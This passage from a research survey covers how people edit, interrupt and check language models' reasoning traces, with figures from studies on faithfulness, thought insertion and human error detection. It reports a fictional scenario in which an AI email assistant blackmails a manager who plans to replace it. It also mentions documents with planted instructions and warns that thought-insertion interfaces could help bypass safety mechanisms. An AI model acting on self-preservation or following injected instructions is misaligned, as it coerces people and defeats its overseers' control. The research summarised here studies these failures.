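| ExClaim, label F1 after up to three rounds | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
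| AmbiguousSnopes, label F1 after up to three rounds | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The first two rows come from Zhou and colleagues. STEM20K is their set of 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and Gaokao-MM contains questions from Chinese university entrance exams. On STEM20K, one round of dialogue corrected 24% of the answers the model first got wrong, and one round of editing corrected 45%. After four rounds, the pass rate was 80.4% with dialogue and 86.7% with editing. The researchers ran each test twice and counted a question as passed if either run succeeded, which raises all these figures.

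The simulated corrector, another language model, compares each answer with a reference solution and writes feedback, which can reveal the answer. In one of the paper's geometry examples, the corrector in the dialogue condition tells the model that a coordinate should be 3/2 instead of −3/2, and the model then writes 3/2. The first-round pass rate on STEM20K rises to 82.4% in an "expert" mode, where the corrector may also do part of the calculation, so a higher score can mean that the corrector did more of the work.

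The dialogue and editing runs also differed in more than where the correction was entered. The dialogue runs kept the full, uncompressed history, while the editing runs used a cleaned-up prompt without it. When Zhou and colleagues turned off the clean-up step, the correction rate fell by 23%, and without the reprompter it fell by 18%. A dialogue system that prepared its prompts as carefully might therefore gain some of the same advantage. After five rounds, Deep Interaction led another baseline, which used step-by-step interaction, by only 96.8% to 96.1%.

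Sahnan and colleagues used 987 claims from four fact-checking websites for ExClaim. Their corrector was GPT-4o-mini with access to the published fact-check and the correct label. The lead of 0.04 over dialogue on ExClaim has a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so it could be due to chance. On AmbiguousSnopes, which has 172 claims that are neither wholly true nor wholly false, the interval for the lead over dialogue is −0.001 to 0.14. The improvement over the model alone is clearer, with intervals of 0.07 to 0.16 on ExClaim and 0.001 to 0.16 on AmbiguousSnopes.

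An F1 of 0.28 is low, given that the corrector sees the right label and has up to three rounds to explain the mistakes. Fine-grained labels, with neighbouring options such as "mixture" and "mostly false", make the task hard. But the corrector can easily detect errors, so most of the difficulty must be in putting the correction into words and getting the model to act on it.

Trace edits had a larger advantage in reasoning quality, which Sahnan and colleagues measured by how well the trace matched the professional fact-checking article. On ExClaim, Co-FactChecker scored 0.36 and dialogue scored 0.23. But the dialogue score covered only the trace from the last turn, and it rose to 0.32 when the researchers joined and summarised the traces from all turns. The corrector had also read the article used for scoring, so any wording it passed on could raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

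The lead over dialogue shrank with some larger models. On AmbiguousSnopes it was 0.08 with a 14-billion-parameter model, 0.04 with a 32-billion model and 0.02 with both a 70-billion model and GLM 5.2. This would be expected if stronger models are better at setting aside an error that remains in the context. However, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Gaokao-MM, where the advantage after one round grew from 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points as model size increased from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Because the two systems and tasks differ so much, the reason for the contrast is unclear.

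Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 alongside Qwen models. A current model would probably answer more of the questions correctly without help, and its remaining errors might be harder to fix with an edit.

### What people did and preferred

The sixteen participants in Pang and colleagues' study of Hippo considered two personal dilemmas: whether to step in when parents with cognitive decline struggle with their finances but resent help, and whether to confront a friend who abuses their hospitality. Each participant used Hippo for one dilemma and an ordinary text trace for the other. Participants could edit the text trace too, so the ability to edit alone cannot explain the differences in their ratings, which ran from 1 to 7.

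| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The differences in satisfaction and caution were not statistically significant. Seven participants said Hippo made them more cautious about the response, and seven said it made them less cautious. The result for confidence is weak, because a p-value just under 0.05 can easily arise by chance when a study tests nine ratings.

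All participants responded where Hippo asked for input, but they seldom edited the reasoning on their own initiative. With the text trace, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions. One participant knew that editing was possible but did not know where to start, and another saw nothing that needed changing. People seem to correct reasoning much more when they are asked a specific question than when they are only given an edit button. The section "Whether people notice faulty reasoning" discusses whether participants overlooked faults.

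Sahnan and colleagues tested Co-FactChecker with two professional fact-checkers and three researchers who specialise in fact-checking technology. For each claim, a participant gave three rounds of feedback through trace editing and three through dialogue. Overall, participants preferred trace editing and found it took less effort. In dialogue, they sometimes had to remind the model of the claim, and its reasoning was scattered over several traces. They judged Co-FactChecker better at following instructions, though they also reported ties, and poor behaviour with both methods.

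The study involved five people and 14 claims, so it is evidence about preference and not about accuracy. Participants were lukewarm about whether collaborating with a model would make fact-checking faster, rating it 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "it has potential" and 4 meant "mostly yes". One participant took a couple of rounds to realise that the system was revising the trace in place.

Zhou and colleagues also report a user study in which the time per edit fell from 19.7 to 14.2 and overall satisfaction rose from 6.0 to 7.6. They don't give the number of participants or the unit of time, so these figures are weak evidence.

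### When the correction is wrong

A model that follows corrections closely may also follow mistaken ones. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and warn that the model may rationalise the user's error. If the mailbox user misremembers which publisher issues her newspaper and "corrects" a true sentence, the model can build a coherent argument on her mistake, and that argument may look more convincing than the mistake did on its own.

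An example in their appendix illustrates the danger, although it comes from dialogue rather than a trace edit. The question shows graphs of voltage against current for two power sources. The model correctly stated that a steeper line means a higher internal resistance, but it misread which line was steeper. The corrective message didn't address the misreading and falsely stated that a steeper line means a lower resistance. The model adopted the false rule, applied it to the misread graph and reached the expected answer because the two errors cancelled out. A test that checked only the final answer would count this as a successful correction.

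The same risk is harder to detect in personal decisions. Pang and colleagues warn that users may steer the reasoning with their existing biases, reach a harmful result and become more confident in it. Someone who has decided to take over her parents' finances could delete every consideration against it, and the model would then base its advice on what was left. Hippo also puts the edited text inside the markers for the model's own reasoning, so the format does not show which sentences the user wrote. LangChain, by contrast, adds a note when a reviewer replaces a tool call.

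Co-FactChecker has a partial safeguard against unsupported corrections. The reward model that selects among rewritten steps scores them on whether they follow the feedback and whether the retrieved evidence directly supports them, so an unsupported correction should score lower. But fact-checkers are valuable partly because they know things that the retrieved documents lack, and the evidence criterion also lowers the scores of corrections based on that knowledge. Participants complained that the model treated the retrieved evidence as the only evidence and did not readily follow their guidance.

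The editor can also misapply a sound correction. One participant reported that it had misunderstood their feedback and made incorrect edits, after which the reasoning went wrong and was hard to correct. Sahnan and colleagues conclude that users need ways to inspect proposed edits and recover from bad ones.

The experiments with simulated correctors do not measure how much damage wrong corrections do. Researchers could test it by mixing false corrections with true ones and recording how often the model acts on each kind. The formula for the gain from stepping in would then need two probabilities in place of the single c, namely c₁ for acting on a right correction and c₀ for acting on a wrong one:

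c₁ · p · d − c₀ · (1 − p) · f

As before, p is the share of faulty outputs, d the detection rate and f the share of sound outputs that the person wrongly corrects. Suppose that p = 0.2, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1. If the model acts on 90% of all corrections, the gain is 0.090 − 0.072 = 0.018, or about two more sound results per 100. If it instead questions corrections that conflict with the evidence, and so acts on 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the gain is 0.080 − 0.024 = 0.056. This is about three times as large, although the model follows fewer of the right corrections.

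## Whether the model follows an edit or an interruption

An edit to the written reasoning changes the answer only if the answer depends on the edited part. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer. The prompt can shape the written reasoning, which then shapes the answer, or it can affect the answer directly, bypassing the written reasoning. Editing the written reasoning does not change the prompt's direct effect on the answer.

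Whether the model follows an edit also depends on where the user makes it. Suppose a user asks how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The model writes, "Each base-16 digit takes four bits. There are five digits, so the number has 20 bits." The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. If the user only changes "20" to "19", the model may check the total against the remaining sentence about four bits per digit, get 5 · 4 = 20 and return to its old answer. If the user instead corrects that sentence to say that the leading digit takes three bits and the other four take four each, the model can continue to 3 + 4 · 4 = 19.

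Researchers have tested the effects of such changes by making them with scripts or by hand. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a model acts on a correction, but not about whether users would find the right sentence to change.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version written by a second model and let the first model continue from there. If the answer stays the same wherever the reasoning is cut or corrupted, the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning the model would have given that answer without it.

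One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplies the two and gets 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The edit changed the answer, although the option nearest to 6% was still 7.2%.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Answer changes after a cut | Answer changes after a mistake |
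|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The last two columns are averages over the positions of the cut or mistake. The model depended most on its trace in algebra, where it did badly without one. In school science it usually gave the same answer despite the mistake. This protects against a bad edit, but it also suggests that a good edit would do little in the few cases where the model is wrong. A trace can also influence answers without making them much more accurate. On the logic questions, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

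Rewording the trace barely affected accuracy, so the model was probably not relying on information hidden in its phrasing. Replacing the trace with rows of dots worked no better than having no trace, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit either. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. A more capable model may depend less on its trace, and edits would then have less effect on questions that are easy for it.

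Those traces averaged four sentences, far fewer than current reasoning models write. Later work still finds that answers sometimes depend only weakly on the written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces traces with dots or with reasoning that implies the opposite answer, and reports that models often reason post hoc on its tasks. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing a single step had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases, because the model could recover the correct answer from other steps. If an error appears in several steps, a user may have to correct all of them.

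### Resampling from a chosen sentence

A model samples its tokens, so its answer can change between runs even if nobody edits anything. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore generated 100 continuations with a given sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it. From the second set they kept those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. They then compared the two distributions of answers:

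importance(S) = KL(p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A))

Here S is the original sentence, T is its replacement, A is the answer with S, and A′ is the answer without it. For example, if the model answers "19" in 80% of runs with the sentence and 40% without it, and otherwise answers "20", the importance is 0.4 · log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the sentence makes no difference, the importance is 0.

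By this measure, sentences that set a plan or reconsider an earlier step mattered more than calculations. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence had made calculations seem more important, because the answer often changes when the model finishes a calculation, even though the plan may already have made that calculation inevitable.

The 66666 problem comes from this study. The model was at first heading for an answer of 20 bits, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. That chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. The conversion led to the correct answer, 19, and the model later worked out that it had wrongly counted a leading zero. A user who wanted to correct this trace would do better to change the plan than to adjust a later calculation. The evidence is limited,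 though, to 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems chosen because the model solved them only some of the time.

A model may write a plan again after it has been deleted. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how many times they had to resample a sentence before its content stayed out of the reasoning trace. In their fictional scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a manager who intends to replace it is having an affair, and in some runs the model blackmails him. Statements about its own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision to blackmail. Planning statements were harder to remove, but removing them from the whole trace had a large effect on that decision.

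The mailbox assistant could behave the same way. If the user deletes the sentence that picks the crossword app, the model may soon pick it again, because the app's receipt is still at the top of the mailbox. Replacing the sentence with "She wants to keep the crossword app" gives the model a reason not to pick the app.

### When a typed sentence has less effect

Macar and colleagues call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. To discourage blackmail, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other models or runs. To get on-policy sentences, they resampled at the chosen point and kept those that expressed the intended meaning.

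The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Yet the model's immediate reactions were similar, with handwritten sentences shifting its plan in 64.7% of cases and resampled ones in 67.4%. The model often reacted to a handwritten sentence and then drifted back to its earlier plan.

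The difference must come from what the sentences said and how well they fitted, because the model computes its next token from the text alone, whoever wrote it. Many of the inserted sentences were generic. After "Actually, I'm not sure about this", for instance, the model carried on with its plan. A user who corrects a fact gives the model more information to use.

Results on mathematics problems fit this explanation. Handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

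A user could also stay on-policy by regenerating a step, as Hippo allows, until a version makes the right point. But as with redrawn drafts, regenerating can't supply a fact that only the user knows.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

A user who edits only the written reasoning can miss something that affected the answer. Macar and colleagues credit earlier work, including Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with showing that traces can omit such influences. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a statement that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the trace acknowledges it.

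*Lie to Me* (2026) reports this test for 12 models. A hint had influenced 10,276 answers, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend on the judge, a Claude Sonnet model. A different, two-stage procedure gave an average of 82.6%.

Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. For each of 40 questions on which a hint had made a wrong answer more likely, they chose a reasoning trace that gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The wrong answer usually became more common gradually as they copied more of the trace. The hint had biased many small choices, including whether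 to reconsider, as the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

This makes correction difficult because there may be no single false sentence to fix. Removing the hint is not enough either, since the reasoning it influenced still favours the wrong answer. A user who finds a misleading document in the context should remove it and restart the model's reasoning.

Their study of job applications shows that the affected sentences can look ordinary. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in the name, which suggested a gender and ethnicity. On average, 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men was mediated by which sentences appeared in the trace, though the link was statistically significant for only five of eight résumés. The sentences addressed questions such as whether a candidate was too senior. A reviewer reading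 one trace would see a plausible reason and would have to compare many traces to notice that it came up more often for some names.

Editing a trace can still be useful when the trace doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a trace can faithfully reflect the computation. One of its tests replaces each trace that omits the hint with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace was contributing to it. The test is crude because it removes the whole trace at once and doesn't identify which sentence to edit.

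Asking a model what influenced its answer may not reveal whether it followed an edit. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint into the model's reasoning trace, and the model continued from it as if it were its own thinking. When the answer changed to match the hint, they asked the model why. They concluded that models won't say that the trace shaped their answer.

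### Inserted thoughts

A system can add text to a model's reasoning before anything has gone wrong. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) mostly adds it at the start. For example, if the user asks for an itinerary without commas, the software begins the model's reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

Inserting a thought raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points in four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on 500 prompts with checkable instructions. The effect was larger when the prompt contained a document with an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ignored that instruction in 34.8% of cases without the inserted thought and 50.2% with it. Also adding a reminder to the prompt raised this to 66.4%. For QwQ-32B, the inserted thought alone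 raised the rate from 22.2% to 31.4%, so the model still followed the unwanted instruction in most cases.

Inserted thoughts also made the DeepSeek models refuse at least 40 percentage points more unsafe requests, from a starting rate below 20%. A longer safety instruction increased these refusals further but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Insertions in the middle or near the end of the trace worked less well than those at the start. The paper suggests that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run, which is a problem for users who can only correct an error after reading it. Whether the inserted sentence used "I" or "you" made little difference.

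### Stopping a model or changing the task midway

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models at fixed points while they worked on mathematics and programming problems. Their main tests used three open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They told the model to stop, told it to hurry or gave it new information.

Accuracy was generally lower the earlier the researchers ended the reasoning. But on hard problems, some models kept reasoning after that, either in the answer itself, which could become ten times as long as usual, or in code comments. A user who wants an immediate answer may therefore still have to wait. Telling the models to hurry caused little harm on easy problems, but on harder ones some abandoned their reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

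New information caused the largest losses, up to 60% when it arrived late. In one programming problem, Wu and colleagues corrected the range of scores a jury could award from "0 to y" to "1 to y". The model's reasoning mentioned the correction and its conflict with the original problem, and kept going back and forth. They call this self-doubt and attribute about 80% of the errors after such updates to it, at least when the update came 30% of the way through.

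After the update, the software inserted a short statement, in the model's own voice, that the model had verified the update came from the user and would revise its reasoning. This removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets. It also improved performance on competition mathematics, but a gap remained, and programming was still difficult for Qwen3. Every update in the tests was correct and necessary, but the same statement might also make a model accept a user's mistake more readily.

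When the model accepts an update, continuing can take much less reasoning than restarting. Restarting after 90% of the reasoning would bring the total to about 190% of the original length. On the programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110%, and its accuracy stayed steady wherever in the reasoning the update came.

Agents face an additional difficulty because their earlier actions have already changed something. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which a scripted user added to a request, revised it or withdrew part of it. The updates generally improved success, but unevenly, and even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. If the mailbox user says "the newspaper, not the crossword" after the assistant has filled in the publisher's cancellation form, the assistant must change its goal and clear the form.

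### What users can reach in current products

People who run an open-weight model themselves can stop it at any token, change its reasoning and let it continue. Wu and colleagues note that two interfaces for such users, SillyTavern and oobabooga, already have improvised ways to interrupt a model, such as inserting a new message or discarding the trace and restarting.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues report that the programming interfaces of closed models, which developers offer only as a service, do not support interruptions or updates during reasoning, and that many do not give access to the intermediate trace. They tried to approximate the test by having GPT-5.4-Mini write its reasoning in a visible part of its answer, but they don't consider this a faithful substitute. If a service shows a summary instead of the trace, editing the summary would not change the text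 the model continues from.

Wu and colleagues describe the usual remedy as aborting the run, changing the request and starting again, which discards the work done so far. An approval gate on a plan or tool call doesn't require access to the trace, so a developer can add one to an agent built on a closed model.

Developers have a security reason to keep users from editing the reasoning trace. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* warns that a public interface for inserting thoughts could help malicious users bypass safety mechanisms. This restriction also means that outside researchers have tested edits and interruptions mainly on open-weight models, many of them small. The results may not carry over to the closed models that many people use.

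## Whether people notice faulty reasoning

Even a model that obeyed every correction would cancel the crossword app if the mailbox user read its reasoning and saw nothing wrong. Several studies have asked real people to look for such faults, but in only one did a model act on what they found. The Hippo study can't show whether participants overlooked faults, because its personal dilemmas had no answer key.

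### Detection, false alarms and misplaced trust

Two measures come from the formula for the gain from stepping in: the detection rate, d, and the false-alarm rate, f, at which readers flag sound items. A third, misplaced trust, is the share of wrong answers among those the reader accepts. Suppose an AI gives ten answers, of which five are wrong, and four people read them:

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Misplaced trust |
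|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Skims | 4 | 3 | 40% | 20% | 43% |
| Checks carefully | 4 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Suspects everything | 1 | 0 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The suspicious reader has no misplaced trust but judges only six of the ten answers correctly, the same number as the skimmer. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate shows how well each reader tells wrong answers from right ones. The careful reader scores 60 points, the skimmer and the suspicious reader 20 each, and the reader who accepts everything 0. An explanation that merely persuades lowers both rates, so people accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

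### Agreeing with the verdict

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 online participants saw one picture with a short description, a reasoning trace and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some traces were sound, and the others lacked a necessary step or contained a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

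Participants caught 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 16% of the sound traces. The results depended heavily on whether the verdict matched the label that human annotators had given the scenario:

| Planted error | Flagged, verdict matches label | Flagged, verdict contradicts label | Trust, verdict matches | Trust, verdict contradicts |
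|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People flagged more errors when the verdict contradicted the label, but they also raised many more false alarms. The gap in flagging between contradictory and sound traces was 51 points when the verdict matched the label and 55 points when it didn't, so a mismatch made people more suspicious but barely better at telling faulty reasoning from sound reasoning. They also trusted a system more when its reasoning was contradictory but reached the expected verdict (3.10) than when its reasoning was sound but reached the opposite one (1.97).

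Trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82 across all participants. This may be reasonable, since a verdict that readers can judge directly is good evidence about the system. But a reader who shares the model's mistake is therefore unlikely to discover it by reading the model's reasoning. Participants who missed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound traces, while those who caught one gave 1.99.

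Omissions are hard to notice because there is no false sentence to find. The mailbox assistant, for example, makes a true statement about the latest receipt but never checks whether another receipt fits the request better. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common type of error in traces from six models. Some omissions may be harmless, because a reader can regard the missing step as too obvious to mention.

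Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They flagged 50% of hedged traces, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones, while trust barely changed. These rates seem to include traces without errors, since participants flagged about 58% of the faulty ones overall, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. All participants were asked directly about errors, and people who aren't asked may notice fewer.

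### When readers cannot check the answer

People often consult an AI about questions they can't answer themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated this situation with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but had no advanced training. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

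The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that another model wrote afterwards in support of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The detection and false-alarm rates below are derived from the paper's acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | Misplaced trust |
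|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% | 6 points | 47% |
| Full trace | 46% | 25% | 21 points | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 49% | 34% | 15 points | 44% |
| Argument for | 42% | 26% | 16 points | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 21 points | 41% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, misplaced trust was highest when people saw only the answer, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments increased it compared with showing no explanation. People accepted wrong answers about as often with the full trace (54.0%) as without it (54.2%), but they accepted 75% of right answers with the trace and 60% without it. The trace therefore helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but only by reassuring them about the right ones.

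The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, which makes it closer to pure persuasion. Only the two-sided explanation and the summary lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and the summary did so by just three points. The two-sided explanation gives readers objections to consider, but the model writes them without being told whether the answer is right. In one example with a correct answer, the objections were mostly guesses about possible mistakes in the calculation.

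The two-sided explanation's seven-point advantage over the full trace could easily have arisen by chance, because each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Overall accuracy was 60.4% in both conditions.

Participants judged the AI's answers less accurately when they said that a full trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They may have found some traces unhelpful because those traces were confused, and a confused trace may be a sign of a wrong answer. If so, a polished summary could remove a useful warning.

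### Easy to read and easy to believe

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people found DeepSeek-R1's raw traces harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries or explanations written afterwards. Yet other models were most accurate when trained on the raw traces. Text that is useful for training a model can therefore be hard to understand for a person who has to check it.

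A summary of an AI's reasoning takes less work to read, but it does not necessarily improve the reader's decisions. In a preregistered experiment, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026, *Explaining Too Much?*) had 559 people solve ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law school admission test. Participants saw an AI's answer alone, with a full reasoning trace before it, or with a summary beside it. People trusted the AI more and found the interaction more pleasant with the summary, but they solved the problems no better than with the answer alone, and they did worse with long traces from an open-weight model.

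Participants substantially overestimated their performance in every condition, including the one without a trace, so traces can't be the sole cause. The researchers' analysis linked the overestimation more to how pleasant people found the interaction than to how much they trusted it. People may mistake easy reading for good understanding. The experiment did not vary pleasantness independently, so it can't show that pleasantness caused the overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking users for their own reasoning before they see the AI's.

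### Changing how the reasoning looks

Dividing long text into labelled parts might make errors easier to spot. Lim, Shin and Hong tested this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) with 50 people recruited through university classes. They compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning on school mathematics, factual questions and logic puzzles. In the error task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error, and had to identify the faulty step.

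| Format | Share who preferred it | False-alarm rate | Faulty step correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several chains, with agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

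People did best on both measures of error checking when they read plain step-by-step reasoning. They did much worse with the format that most people preferred, a plan followed by its execution. When Lim and colleagues asked which format best supported critical evaluation, participants most often chose the series of smaller problems. That format had the highest false-alarm rate, although people also found most of its faulty steps.

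These results are based on few judgements. Each participant judged each format once in this task, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two false alarms among 26 sound traces and five among 24. The formats also differed in wording and length, and for factual questions the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats. The experiment gives reason to doubt that more structure always helps, but it can't reliably rank the formats.

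In another task, readers had to identify the step that led most directly to the answer. Their agreement was low in every format, from 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People who want to edit a trace may therefore disagree about where to start.

Interactive displays gave better results in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind Deep Interaction). The study assigned 125 undergraduates to read solutions to school mathematics problems either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive versions. One highlighted parts of the text, another presented the steps as simple code, and the third drew them as a graph. All three listed the problem's key values beside the reasoning, used one colour for each quantity and let readers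 move through the steps.

Students located the faulty step in 66.1% of cases with ordinary text, 79.3% with highlighted text, 80.1% with code and 85.2% with the graph. Their accuracy in judging whether a solution was correct was 73.5% with ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the interactive versions. But nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average.

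The results for locating errors are more convincing, because each solution had four to seven steps and a guess would usually miss. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment gives little information about false alarms. The paper reports the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, probably because someone copied a figure by mistake. But the separate comparisons between ordinary text and each interactive version are still significant for accuracy and error location.

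A similar idea failed in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), although the problems again came from school mathematics. The interface divides the model's solution into self-contained steps, labels each step's goal and assumptions, and lets users click a step to see which earlier ones it depends on. Users who find an error can comment on that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest.

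Eighty online participants each checked four solutions, two of them wrong. Those who used the new interface rated it easier and more useful than ordinary text, but they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the text group. Among participants who recognised at least one error, feedback led to a correct answer in 36% of cases with the new interface and 60% with text. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the interface group, 13 of 37 recognised any error, compared with 24 of 43 in the text group, so the correction figures come from small, selected groups.

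### Where the gains come from

Schröppel suggests that length may explain the result. The structured solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones because each step had to repeat its context. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the reasoning the same and changing its presentation. Readers could also check each step against a list of key values. If a solution used 12 where the problem gave 10, they could see the mismatch without searching the original question. The list therefore made checking easier as well as making the display clearer, and the experiment did not test the list, colours and controls separately.

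Extra effort probably doesn't explain that improvement. Students spent an average of 58 to 60 seconds per solution with the interactive versions and 65 seconds with text, a difference that was not statistically significant. Effort may matter more for two-sided explanations, since the reader has to weigh competing arguments, but the figures from Palod and colleagues don't show whether people thought harder or just became more cautious.

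Task difficulty probably matters more than either. Planted errors in short school problems are in a specific place, and readers can redo the arithmetic. In the exam study, the errors were the model's own, most participants lacked the knowledge to check them, and even with the best explanation people caught only about half. Schröppel also used a model's own errors, which may be one reason his participants did poorly on problems that look easy. High detection rates for planted errors may therefore not apply to the mistakes users encounter in practice.

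False alarms also do more harm as models improve, because there are more correct answers to spoil. If a model acts on every correction, stepping in helps only when p · d is greater than (1 − p) · f, where p is the share of answers that are wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When one answer in ten is wrong, the detection rate has to be more than nine times the false-alarm rate. In the exam study, readers who saw full traces had a detection rate of 46% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. If those rates stayed the same with one answer in ten wrong, and each false alarm spoiled a correct answer, their corrections would leave about 18 fewer correct answers per 100.

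The same calculation gives different results for two formats that looked similar in the study by Lim and colleagues. If the detection rate is taken to be the share of errors that participants located, plain step-by-step reasoning would add about 3 sound answers per 100, while the series of smaller problems would lose about 10. Readers who rarely see errors may raise fewer false alarms than these participants did, but they may also stop looking for them.

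## Correcting concepts and features inside a model

A concept bottleneck model lists named values, such as "striped chest: no", which the user can check one by one against the picture or document, whereas someone checking a reasoning trace has to find the fault in running text. In the basic design, the model computes its answer from those values alone, so a corrected value enters the calculation directly. A model that reasons in text can disregard an edited sentence in what it writes next.

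### From input to concepts to label

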